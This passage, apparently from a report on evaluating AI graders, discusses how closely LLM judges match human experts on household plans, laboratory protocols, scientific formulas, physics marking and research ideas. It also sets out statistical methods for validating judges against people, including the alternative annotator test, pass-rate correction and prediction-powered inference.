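The choice of definition can change results substantially. The three-analyst judge rated 82% of GPT-4o's solutions feasible but only 21% effective. Tian and colleagues' raters, whose definition covers both qualities, accepted 61.4% of the older GPT-4's solutions to solvable problems. The studies used different selections of problems and ways of generating solutions, but the strict wording of "effective" probably explains part of the gap between the studies. The students' instructions required a solution to resolve the problem fully, so a plan that removed most of a wine stain would fail.

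All of these graders also have difficulty with unusual solutions. The researchers behind the three-analyst judge warn that it may reject an unconventional solution because it doesn't resemble anything familiar. Their accuracy figures don't separate ordinary uses of objects from unusual ones, so they can't show how often this happens.

### The ratings released with MacGyver

The human ratings that Tian and colleagues released would allow a much larger test. They cover more than 4,000 answers, compared with 50 in the three-analyst study and 240 in AdaPlanBench. The raters also agreed with one another far more than the student volunteers did. Both studies recruited new annotators instead of using these ratings.

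AdaPlanBench had good reason to do so, because removing the tool lists changed the problems. An answer that Tian and colleagues' raters rejected for using an unavailable hammer might work in a home that has one. The three-analyst judge uses the original problems, so the released ratings would suit it better, although its separate verdicts on feasibility and effectiveness would first have to be combined into one.

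The ratings have been public long enough that newer models may have been trained on them. A model that had memorized the rating of the towel answer could reject it without assessing whether a towel would work. Changing a detail so that the correct verdict reverses, such as replacing the towel with a length of plastic pipe, would help show whether the model was relying on memorized ratings.

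## How closely have graders matched experts on scientific work?

On narrow questions about scientific work, such as whether a formula contains a particular term, graders have agreed with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. They have been less reliable at judging whether a whole procedure or argument would work. One grader of laboratory protocols approved many that experts then marked down. In a 2026 study of research ideas, the strongest grader matched experts as closely as experts matched one another on every quality except soundness.

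### A stepped rubric for a laboratory protocol

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built an early grader for scientific procedures. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes problems in which a model must write step-by-step instructions that would take a human expert several hours to write. The models tested are from 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but the grader's disagreement with experts could easily recur with newer models.

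In the main example, the model must explain how to engineer a petunia that survives a pesticide without spreading the new gene to other plants. The expected answer is to put the gene in the chloroplasts, small compartments in plant cells that have their own DNA. Petunias inherit that DNA from the mother plant, so pollen is unlikely to spread the gene.

Specialists wrote a rubric with requirements for each score from 0 to 10, and each level includes everything the lower levels require. An answer gets at least 1 if it identifies the enzyme that the pesticide disables and puts the resistant version in the chloroplast. Higher scores require laboratory details and advice on what to do if a step fails. The grader works up the levels, stops at the first unmet requirement, and returns the last level the answer passed. The score is meant to reflect how likely the protocol is to succeed. An answer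 that scores 5 or more counts as feasible, because lower-scoring answers lack something fundamental.

One omission therefore limits the score however good the rest of the answer is. If two answers both miss a requirement at level 3, both get 2, even if one would otherwise have reached 8 and the other only 3. To distinguish such answers, the grader also awards partial credit. Each requirement in the rubric is worth 1 to 4 points, depending on its importance and difficulty, and the answer gets a percentage of the total, which can be high even if the answer is infeasible.

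The grader marks each answer ten times, and the institute reports the median. This removes the effect of an occasional odd mark, but it can make a frequent mistake even more frequent. Suppose the grader has a 70% chance of overlooking a missing requirement each time it marks an answer, independently of the other times. At least six of the ten gradings would then contain the mistake about 85% of the time, so the median would be wrong more often than a single grading.

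### Why the experts marked the protocols down

For each task, two experts regraded five randomly chosen answers that the grader had called feasible. On the petunia task, they downgraded more than 70% of the sample, usually because the answer proposed only a generic vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the chloroplast. The rubric required answers to name a specific vector, but the grader tended to accept generic ones.

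The experts followed the rubric closely rather than using their own discretion. Their disagreement with the grader was therefore about what the rubric required, and is weak evidence of whether the petunia would survive the pesticide. Pencharz and colleagues question whether naming the vector makes success more likely. They suggest dropping the requirement if experts consider it unnecessary, or stating in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong. Either change would probably make the grader and the experts agree more often, but the grader would get better at recognising protocols that work only if the change correctly reflects whether naming the vector matters.

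The 70% figure is also very rough. If the experts downgraded four answers out of five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. A downgraded answer isn't necessarily infeasible, since the experts could have lowered its score from 7 to 5.

Checking only accepted answers can't reveal wrong rejections. The grader called 86% of the answers from o1-preview, the best model tested, feasible. In a hypothetical set of 100 such answers, experts might score 60 of the 86 accepted ones below 5, leaving 26 feasible answers among those accepted and 14 rejected answers that nobody checked. The experts' results would be the same whether or not those 14 were feasible, but the grader's sensitivity (the share of feasible answers it accepts) could be anywhere from 100%, if all 14 were infeasible, down to 65% (26 of 40), if all 14 were feasible.

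The institute concentrated on accepted answers because instructions that work have the most serious implications. But Pencharz and colleagues also warn that the grader will score a valid method too low if the rubric omits it, and their check can't show how often this happens. They found that the grader occasionally credited an answer with information it didn't contain. After several rounds of revisions to the rubric and prompt, the grader's scores correlated strongly with experts' scores, but little of that work carried over to new tasks.

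### What the institute has published since

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), published by the institute, presents a statistical method for finding out why a grader and a person disagree. The method treats each score as the result of several influences, including who graded the answer, which model wrote it and how long it is. Given human and machine scores for the same answers, it estimates how much stricter or more lenient the grader is on average, and whether the gap widens for longer answers or for answers from a particular model. Each estimate comes with a range of uncertainty.

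The examples in Dubois and colleagues' paper use simulated scores, so they demonstrate the analysis but don't show how accurate any real grader is. The method could have measured the grader's leniency on the petunia answers, but somebody would still have had to read the answers to discover that the vector was the cause. The method would also have needed human scores for some of the rejected answers.

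The AI Security Institute later reported, in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, that in late 2024 models first wrote protocols that were judged accurate, and that these have since proved feasible in a wet lab, where people work with real biological materials. Lab trials test a grader better than a second reading of the protocol does, provided that they include some protocols the grader rejected.

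Other rubric-based graders have had mixed results. RAND, an American research organisation, reports average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for its graders of open-ended answers. The best did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts and cost far less. Matching non-experts is a low standard for something like the petunia task, where a non-expert might not know what a vector is.

### Narrow checks on scientific formulas

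A judge can match experts closely when each question is small and the judge has what it needs to answer it. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models scientific data and asked for a formula that explains it. A formula can fit the data well and still be wrong. On one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

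The researchers used three judges, each with a limited task:

- The validity judge goes through a checklist for each problem, marking items such as "never negative" as satisfied or not.
- The structure judge compares the proposed formula with a hidden one that generated the data, and chooses one of five levels from "unrelated" to "fully recovered".
- The memorisation judge decides whether a formula written without seeing any data has the same form as the published one.

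The validity judge can run the formula as well as read it. For example, it can check whether the output rises with temperature by varying the temperature while holding the other inputs at typical values. The structure judge compares proposals with the hidden formula. If that formula is a published earthquake equation with several added terms, a proposal that recovers only the published part gets 0.5.

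Five experts then labelled 135 items for each judge without seeing the judge's verdicts. The table compares each judge's verdicts with the experts' combined labels, and the experts' labels with one another in pairs.

| Judge | Exact agreement | Kappa, judge and experts | Average kappa between experts (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 92% | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91) |
| Structure | 67% | 0.84 (weighted) | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.90) |
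| Memorisation | 89% | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.88) |

Exact agreement on structure looks low because the scale has five levels, but the judge was within one level of the experts on 98.5% of items. GPT-5.4-mini, a fairly small model, judged both validity and structure, so the results are probably due more to the design of the questions than to unusual knowledge of science.

The comparison favours the judges in two ways. Five experts' combined label is steadier than one expert's, so it is easier to match. Huang and colleagues also sampled evenly across the judges' possible verdicts, which tends to raise kappa.

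The 135 validity items contained 892 checks, an average of about 6.6 each. Even at 92% agreement per check, about 42% of the formulas would have at least one disagreement if disagreements were independent. The validity score is the share of checks passed, so most single disagreements change it only a little.

If the judge finds that a formula hides a lookup table or too many fitted constants, the whole validity score becomes zero, regardless of the other items. A grader of plans could likewise average the minor criteria but let a fatal flaw, such as the iron touching the pizza, override them.

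### Physics questions, plots and essays

In physics coursework, how closely graders agree depends on the type of work. Yeadon and colleagues, whose five models accepted the wrong answer about the swimming pool, also had their models grade exam questions, essays and plots. The table gives Spearman correlations between markers' rankings of the answers.

| Work | Agreement between human markers | Models without a solution or guidance | Models with one |
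|---|---|---|---|
| 1,151 school and textbook questions | All three gave the same mark on 77% | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| 771 university exam questions | One marker each | 0.61 to 0.69 | Not tested |
| 1,400 plots from a laboratory course | About 0.8 | Not tested | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| 55 scripts of five short essays | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.05 |

The models agreed with people less on the exam questions than on the school and textbook questions. The school and textbook questions mostly carry one or two marks and often have a single correct answer. Exam questions usually carry three to six marks for several steps of working, which gives a marker more to assess. Some of the gap could also come from the exam having only one human marker, whose individual quirks lower the correlation.

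The plots don't have one correct appearance, but the markers' scale describes visible features such as clear labels, units and sensible axes. Of the three models that could read images, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error. Its total was off by 4.2 marks out of 70 on average, while pairs of human markers differed by 2.4 to 5.2. The models also saw the notebook containing the work that led up to each plot, which gave them some help.

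The human markers' essay marks were so weakly related to each other that the average mark barely measures quality. The models' poor results on the essays therefore may not mean that they graded badly.

Even with marking guidance, the models ranked the essays no better than chance. When Yeadon and colleagues added five example scripts with their marks, the average error of the models' combined mark fell from about 13 points out of 100 to 3, which is smaller than the typical difference of 7 between two people. But the ranking still didn't improve, so the models had apparently learned only what marks essays usually get. Judging from the spread of the human marks, someone who gave every script 66 without reading it would have been off by only about 2 points.

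On the school and textbook questions, where there was something definite to compare, a reference solution raised every model's correlation with the human marks. When the reference solution was false, the correlations fell only to between 0.59 and 0.74, but the marks became much less accurate. A grader with a flawed reference could therefore still be somewhat useful for ranking systems while giving badly wrong pass rates.

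The type of question also affects whether disagreement between models can reveal errors. On the school and textbook questions, which the models marked without solutions, the 20% of answers they disagreed on most contained 59% of the total error. If people re-marked those answers, the average error on the rest would be about half that of the full set. On the plots, using disagreement to choose which answers to re-mark worked no better than choosing at random.

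### Research ideas and soundness

Research ideas have no answer key and are judged on much broader qualities. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a database to help models propose ideas for AI research, and used language models to judge the ideas. To check these judgments, three human experts scored 72 ideas from six systems, covering 12 fields, without knowing which system had produced each idea. The experts and the language models scored the same six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness.

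Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest judge, at 0.43. GPT-6 Astra also wrote all 72 ideas, using the six systems. A general preference for its own work would raise all its scores together, so it wouldn't increase the correlation.

The difference between 0.59 and 0.57 is far too small to show that the model is better than an expert, because with 72 ideas, a correlation of 0.59 on one quality is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.7. If the 0.59 measures agreement with the three experts' average, it should be compared with how well a fourth expert would match that average. Given a correlation of 0.57 between individual experts, the fourth expert's correlation would be about 0.67, which is higher than the model's.

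The model's results were good except on soundness, which was also the quality the experts agreed on least. Judging soundness means deciding whether the key assumptions are clear, the method suits the problem, and the expected results would follow from the method. This is close to asking whether a plan would work. For example, a plan to flatten dough with a rolled towel would score badly, because pressing dough with something soft wouldn't make it even. But soundness omits part of feasibility, since the judges were told not to deduct marks just because an idea would be expensive to carry out.

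The pattern was similar for household plans, where judges agreed with people least on physical plausibility and effectiveness. On both kinds of work, judges seem to have the most difficulty predicting what the proposed actions would lead to.

Soundness scores also rise with detail. Liu and colleagues expanded short descriptions of ideas into full research plans without changing the core idea. The average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5 in one of their two systems and from about 3.5 to 4.0 in the other. Contribution scores changed by at most 0.14 with either judge. The researchers conclude that soundness scores mainly reflect how detailed the description is.

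That conclusion may go too far, because the expanded plans explained mechanisms and assumptions that the short versions left out, and filling a real gap can make an argument sounder. For example, a pizza plan that says when to turn the parcel over is better than one that doesn't. Expert ratings of both versions would help show whether the higher scores were deserved. Until someone collects them, a high score for a long plan is weaker evidence of quality than the same score for a short one.

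Nobody carried these ideas out, so even perfect agreement with the experts would leave open whether the ideas work.

### Expert juries in innovation contests

Contests for climate solutions also need people to judge proposals before anyone has tried them. Expert juries usually do this, but specialists are scarce and expensive. *Idea Evaluation for Solutions to Specialized Problems* (Gimpel, Laubacher and colleagues, 2025) compared juries' evaluations with those of crowds and a language model.

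They conclude that both crowds and language models can evaluate such ideas. The crowd did worse in contests that required more specialised knowledge, but the model did not. This is probably because the model was trained on text from many specialised fields, while most members of a crowd know only a few. The result is encouraging for technical problems that non-experts would struggle to judge, but a jury's opinion of an idea probably reflects its appeal and potential impact as well as its feasibility. A model could match the jury on appeal and impact and still miss a physical flaw.

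### What goes with high agreement

Language models matched human graders best where the humans agreed with one another. This is partly unavoidable, because a model can't consistently match people who disagree. But the physics results suggest that the type of work matters too, because some models that ranked plots well couldn't rank essays.

The questions with high agreement also concerned something the judge could find or test, such as whether an axis has a label or whether a formula ever gives a negative value, which a program can check. A task doesn't need a single correct answer for this, as the plots show. Soundness is harder to judge because the evidence isn't all in the text. Readers have to draw on their own knowledge of how the method would behave, and two experts may draw on different knowledge. The explanations of feasibility in SFBench posed the same problem, and experts graded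 them by hand.

Written criteria help less than one might expect. The petunia rubric was detailed, and its requirement for a named vector was easy to check, but the grader still applied it too loosely. The essay guidance covered course content but didn't give the markers a shared way to tell a good essay from a mediocre one.

Replacing feasibility with questions about visible details may make grading easier, but it can also reject workable answers. For example, people and models would probably agree on whether an answer to the dough problem uses a hard cylinder. That question would correctly reject the towel and accept the wine bottle, but it would wrongly reject the cutting board.

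## How should a grader be validated against people?

In a validation study, people and a grader judge the same solutions, and researchers compare their verdicts. The level of agreement depends on the people as well as the grader. In one study, a grader's scores for a set of summaries correlated at 0.55 with experts' ratings but at only 0.04 with crowdworkers' ratings. Agreement is therefore useful evidence only if the people can tell which solutions work.

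### Designing the study

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends using experts, or at least well-trained crowdworkers, as the human judges. But even an expert may not know the answer, and a metallurgist asked about an alloy that nobody has made may have to guess. If the raters are guessing, a grader's agreement with them is weak evidence about which solutions work. One way to check the raters is to include some solutions with known outcomes, without telling them which ones, and count how many they judge correctly.

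The solutions used to validate a grader should come from the systems it will score and should include some that it rejects, unlike those in the AI Security Institute's check of the petunia protocols.

A random sample is representative overall but contains few examples of the rarer errors. Among 100 random GPT-4 solutions to solvable MacGyver problems, about 38 would be infeasible, and only about four of those would involve a spatial mistake. Four examples are too few to tell whether a grader catches such mistakes. Even with 20 examples, a grader that caught 14 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Researchers can add examples of a rare error, as long as they report those results separately from the overall agreement.

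A validation study should also report the grader's agreement with people on each criterion. When Calderon and colleagues had models assess photographs of skin lesions, the models did well enough on colour to replace a human annotator, but struggled with shape, such as whether a border was irregular. A single average would have hidden this difference, and for plans it could hide that a grader detects missing tools but accepts tools that wouldn't work.

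Norman and colleagues' audit found large gaps between raw agreement and kappa. They also recommend running a judge at least three times, swapping the order of answers, and using at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness. A feasibility grader has little need for the preference benchmark. A second set of physical problems would be more useful because it would show whether good results on the first set carry over.

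### One judge, two panels

In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) tested how much a judge's agreement with humans depends on which humans it is compared with. The test used SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had six Qwen2.5 models rate the same summaries and compared their scores with each panel's average. The table gives the range of correlations across the four qualities for the largest model.

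| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge probably doesn't explain the low agreement with the crowdworkers. Average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, which is 64 times the size, but agreement with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053 at any size.

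The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they weren't answering at random, but their ratings didn't distinguish between the systems. The choice of system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on which article was being summarized. Narayanan did not find out why.

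Checking whether the raters agree with one another would not have revealed this problem. For coherence, the estimated reliability of the panel's average, meaning how well it would correlate with the average of another panel of the same kind, looks fine at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. A better check is whether the ratings separate the things the study is meant to compare. In a study of plans, raters might score every answer to an easy-looking problem high and every answer to a difficult one low. They would agree with one another, but their ratings couldn't show whether a grader can tell the towel from the wine bottle.

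The study used only one dataset, one family of older models and one prompt. It also doesn't show that the experts were right. They rated the summaries twice, and saw one another's scores before the second round. The crowdworkers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49. The experts' agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds, so some of their consistency came from the two-round procedure.

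Still, the study is a strong reason not to cite a judge's agreement with human raters on one dataset as evidence about another. Narayanan changed only the human ratings, and the correlation almost disappeared. A new dataset usually changes the problems, criteria and instructions as well. Few datasets allow this check, because most merge their raters' scores into one or use only one group of raters. Of the 13 Narayanan examined, only SummEval had everything needed to compare two panels item by item.

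### The human ceiling and its limits

When a panel's average is partly noise, even a very good grader won't match it perfectly. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the average's reliability. For example, five students assessed MacGyver solutions for the three-analyst judge, and their average had an estimated reliability of about 0.60. A grader that perfectly predicted the average of an enormous panel of similar students would be expected to correlate with the average of these five at only about 0.77.

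This ceiling limits a grader's agreement with the panel, not its accuracy. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with fixed answer categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. A grader that notices a flaw most of the raters missed therefore loses marks for it. Anything that makes raters agree more, such as showing them one another's scores, raises the ceiling even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

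Some solutions also have more than one defensible rating. Suppose a plan needs a steady hand, but the instructions don't say whose hand to imagine. A rater might find both "feasible" and "infeasible" reasonable but have to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study how such forced choices affect validation. In the published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they call this "rating indeterminacy".

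The problem is that people and a grader may settle these toss-ups differently. Suppose 80 of 100 plans have one correct verdict and the other 20 have two defensible ones:

| | Right on the 80 clear plans | Matches raters' choice on the other 20 | Apparent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 78 | 0 | 78% |
| Grader B | 68 | 20 | 88% |

Grader B looks better, although it makes 12 real mistakes and grader A makes two. This example is extreme, but Guerdan and colleagues found a substantial effect when five commercial models judged whether online comments were toxic. The usual method selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings.

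They suggest asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for when both answers are reasonable. For physical plans, "maybe" should be separate from "I don't know", because raters can be unsure for two reasons. The question may be ambiguous, for example about whose hand to imagine, which better instructions can resolve. Or the rater may not know a fact, such as whether a towel can flatten dough.

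### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues' test, or alt-test, asks whether a grader could take the place of one of the human raters. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Set aside one rater. For each item, check whether the grader or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the grader did at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the grader.
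3. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the grader being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Repeat with each rater set aside in turn, correcting for the number of tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose that, on 100 plans, the grader agrees with the remaining raters better than the rater set aside does on 10, worse on 15, and equally well on 75. Counting ties for both, the grader's share is 85% and the rater's is 90%. With a margin of 0.2, the grader clearly wins (t = −3.0), but with a margin of 0.1, it doesn't (t = −1.0). The same results would justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker. Giving experts the larger margin makes sense if the aim is to save expensive labour, but it is a poor rule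 when a mistake could injure someone. The test allows stricter settings for such cases.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with some kind of prompt. But a pass can mean little when most items deserve the same rating. People gave 89% of SummEval's summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral-v3, a small model, passed on consistency because it also gave mostly top scores. A grader that called nearly every plan safe could pass the same way, so the study should also report sensitivity and specificity.

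The alt-test compares the grader with individual raters, so each rater has to judge many items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the grader's, and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. By default, the grader passes if the replacement increases disagreement by significantly less than 10%. This test would suit ratings like MacGyver's, where three people from a pool of 160 rated each answer.

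With step-by-step prompts, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed. About 100 items were often enough. But when agreement among the human raters fell below 0.1, a simulated grader that answered at random sometimes passed. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. The students who assessed the MacGyver solutions had an average kappa of 0.23, just above that threshold.

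### Correcting a pass rate

A grader with known error rates can still give a useful pass rate. Lee and colleagues use a formula that epidemiologists developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader passes 60% of a system's solutions, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The estimated share of feasible solutions is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 0.30 ÷ 0.60, which is 50%. If 50 of 100 solutions are feasible, the grader accepts 45 of them and 15 of the 50 infeasible ones, which matches the 60% pass rate.

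The denominator shows how much the grader's verdicts depend on whether a solution is feasible. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts feasible and infeasible solutions equally often. A small denominator magnifies errors. The grader in the earlier kappa example has 84% sensitivity and 35% specificity, which gives a denominator of only 0.19, so a one-point error in the observed rate shifts the estimate by about five points.

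The formula also requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which researchers have to estimate from solutions that people have labelled. Suppose the grader scores 10,000 solutions and people label 200, half of them feasible. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 59% for the true rate. With 50 labels, the interval is about 32% to 68%. Grading more solutions automatically would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

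If people labelled 200 random solutions and ignored the grader, the margin of error would be only about seven points. Lee and colleagues found that the corrected grader does better than this only if its sensitivity and specificity are both above about 85%, assuming that the two are equal and that half of the solutions are feasible. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The correction is attractive mainly because researchers might be able to measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them for other systems, with no new human labels.

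### When error rates differ between systems

Reusing error rates is risky because a grader may be more accurate on some systems' solutions than on others'. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of feasible plans and catches 95% of plans that use a missing tool, but only 50% of plans that misuse an available one. Systems A and B both produce feasible plans half the time, but half of A's infeasible plans use a missing tool, compared with a tenth of B's.

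| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Specificity | 72.5% | 54.5% |
| Observed pass rate | 59% | 68% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 64% |

The systems are equally good, but B appears nine points better. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens this false gap to 14 points. Better systems may well resemble B, since they are likely to stop making the obvious mistakes first.

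*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case with real data. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded a tie. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

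Fiedler recommends measuring this figure separately for each system, with its uncertainty, before sharing a correction. That uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save, and a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the measured differences were within the margin of error and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

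### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids having to estimate sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of one system's solutions, and the grader scores both that sample and a much larger set from the same system. The simplest version is:

estimate = automatic pass rate on the large set + (human pass rate − automatic pass rate on the labelled sample)

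Suppose the grader passes 60% of the 10,000 solutions. On the 200 labelled ones, it passes 61% and people pass 49%. The grader's pass rate is 12 points higher than people's on the sample, so the estimate of the share people would pass among all 10,000 is 60% − 12%, or 48%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the grader gets:

estimate = human pass rate + weight × (automatic pass rate on the large set − automatic pass rate on the labelled sample)

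A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human labels. Here it is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 48.4%. If the grader is useless, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate is just the human pass rate, so a bad grader does little harm to the estimate.

For a grader with the error rates above and a true pass rate of 50%, the methods compare as follows:

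| Method | Centre of the estimates | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pass rate, uncorrected | 60% | ±1 point |
| Corrected with sensitivity and specificity | 50% | ±9 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 50% | ±7 points |
| PPI++ with the same 200 labels | 50% | ±5.5 points |

The uncorrected rate looks the most precise but is ten points too high. PPI++ does about as well as 320 human labels would alone. It beats the correction formula because it also uses the share of labelled solutions that people accepted.

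But this only works if the labelled sample represents the solutions in the large set. If people labelled mostly easy problems and the large set is mostly hard ones, the estimate can be wrong. The correction formula still works if the share of feasible solutions changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. PPI++ generally needs new labels for each system, which makes it more expensive but safer for comparing systems. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points instead of 5.

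### Human opinion or physical trial?

All these methods estimate what the human labellers would have concluded, so if the labellers are wrong about what works, the corrected pass rate will be wrong too. For example, many people would probably agree with ChatGPT, wrongly, that cutting a piece off a lump of clay helps it float.

Shared mistakes can make the worse of two graders look better. Suppose raters misjudge 10 of 100 plans. Grader A makes eight of the same mistakes and misjudges three other plans, while grader B shares none of the raters' mistakes and misjudges one other plan. Grader A agrees with the raters on 95 plans and grader B on only 89, although A makes 11 mistakes and B makes one.

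| | Agreement with raters | Correct when people try the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 95% | 89% |
| Grader B | 89% | 99% |

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared by people and models limit every test that relies on human ratings. They compared their test with known answers on one set of photographs. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is reassuring, but the photographs were easy for people, who labelled 94% of them correctly. Predicting whether an untried plan will work can be much harder, as it was for the reviewers of research ideas in Si and colleagues' study.

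A physical trial is a better standard for whether a plan works, but it needs careful design. Someone has to define success in advance, such as how even the dough must be, and follow the plan as written without fixing its mistakes. One attempt is rarely enough, because the result may reflect clumsiness or luck rather than the quality of the plan. Even after three failures in three attempts, the plan's true success rate could be as high as about 63%. Trials are also a poor way to judge safety, since a dangerous plan may work without incident the first few times.

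Researchers can use both human ratings and real trials as standards. They could have people rate 1,000 plans, carry out a random 50 of them, and combine the results using prediction-powered inference, with the trials replacing the usual human labels and the ratings replacing the automatic ones. The 50 should include plans that the raters rejected, because both people and graders might dismiss an unusual plan that works.

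When a plan is too dangerous or expensive to try, expert opinion may be the best standard available, though people may still be able to test a single disputed claim in it.
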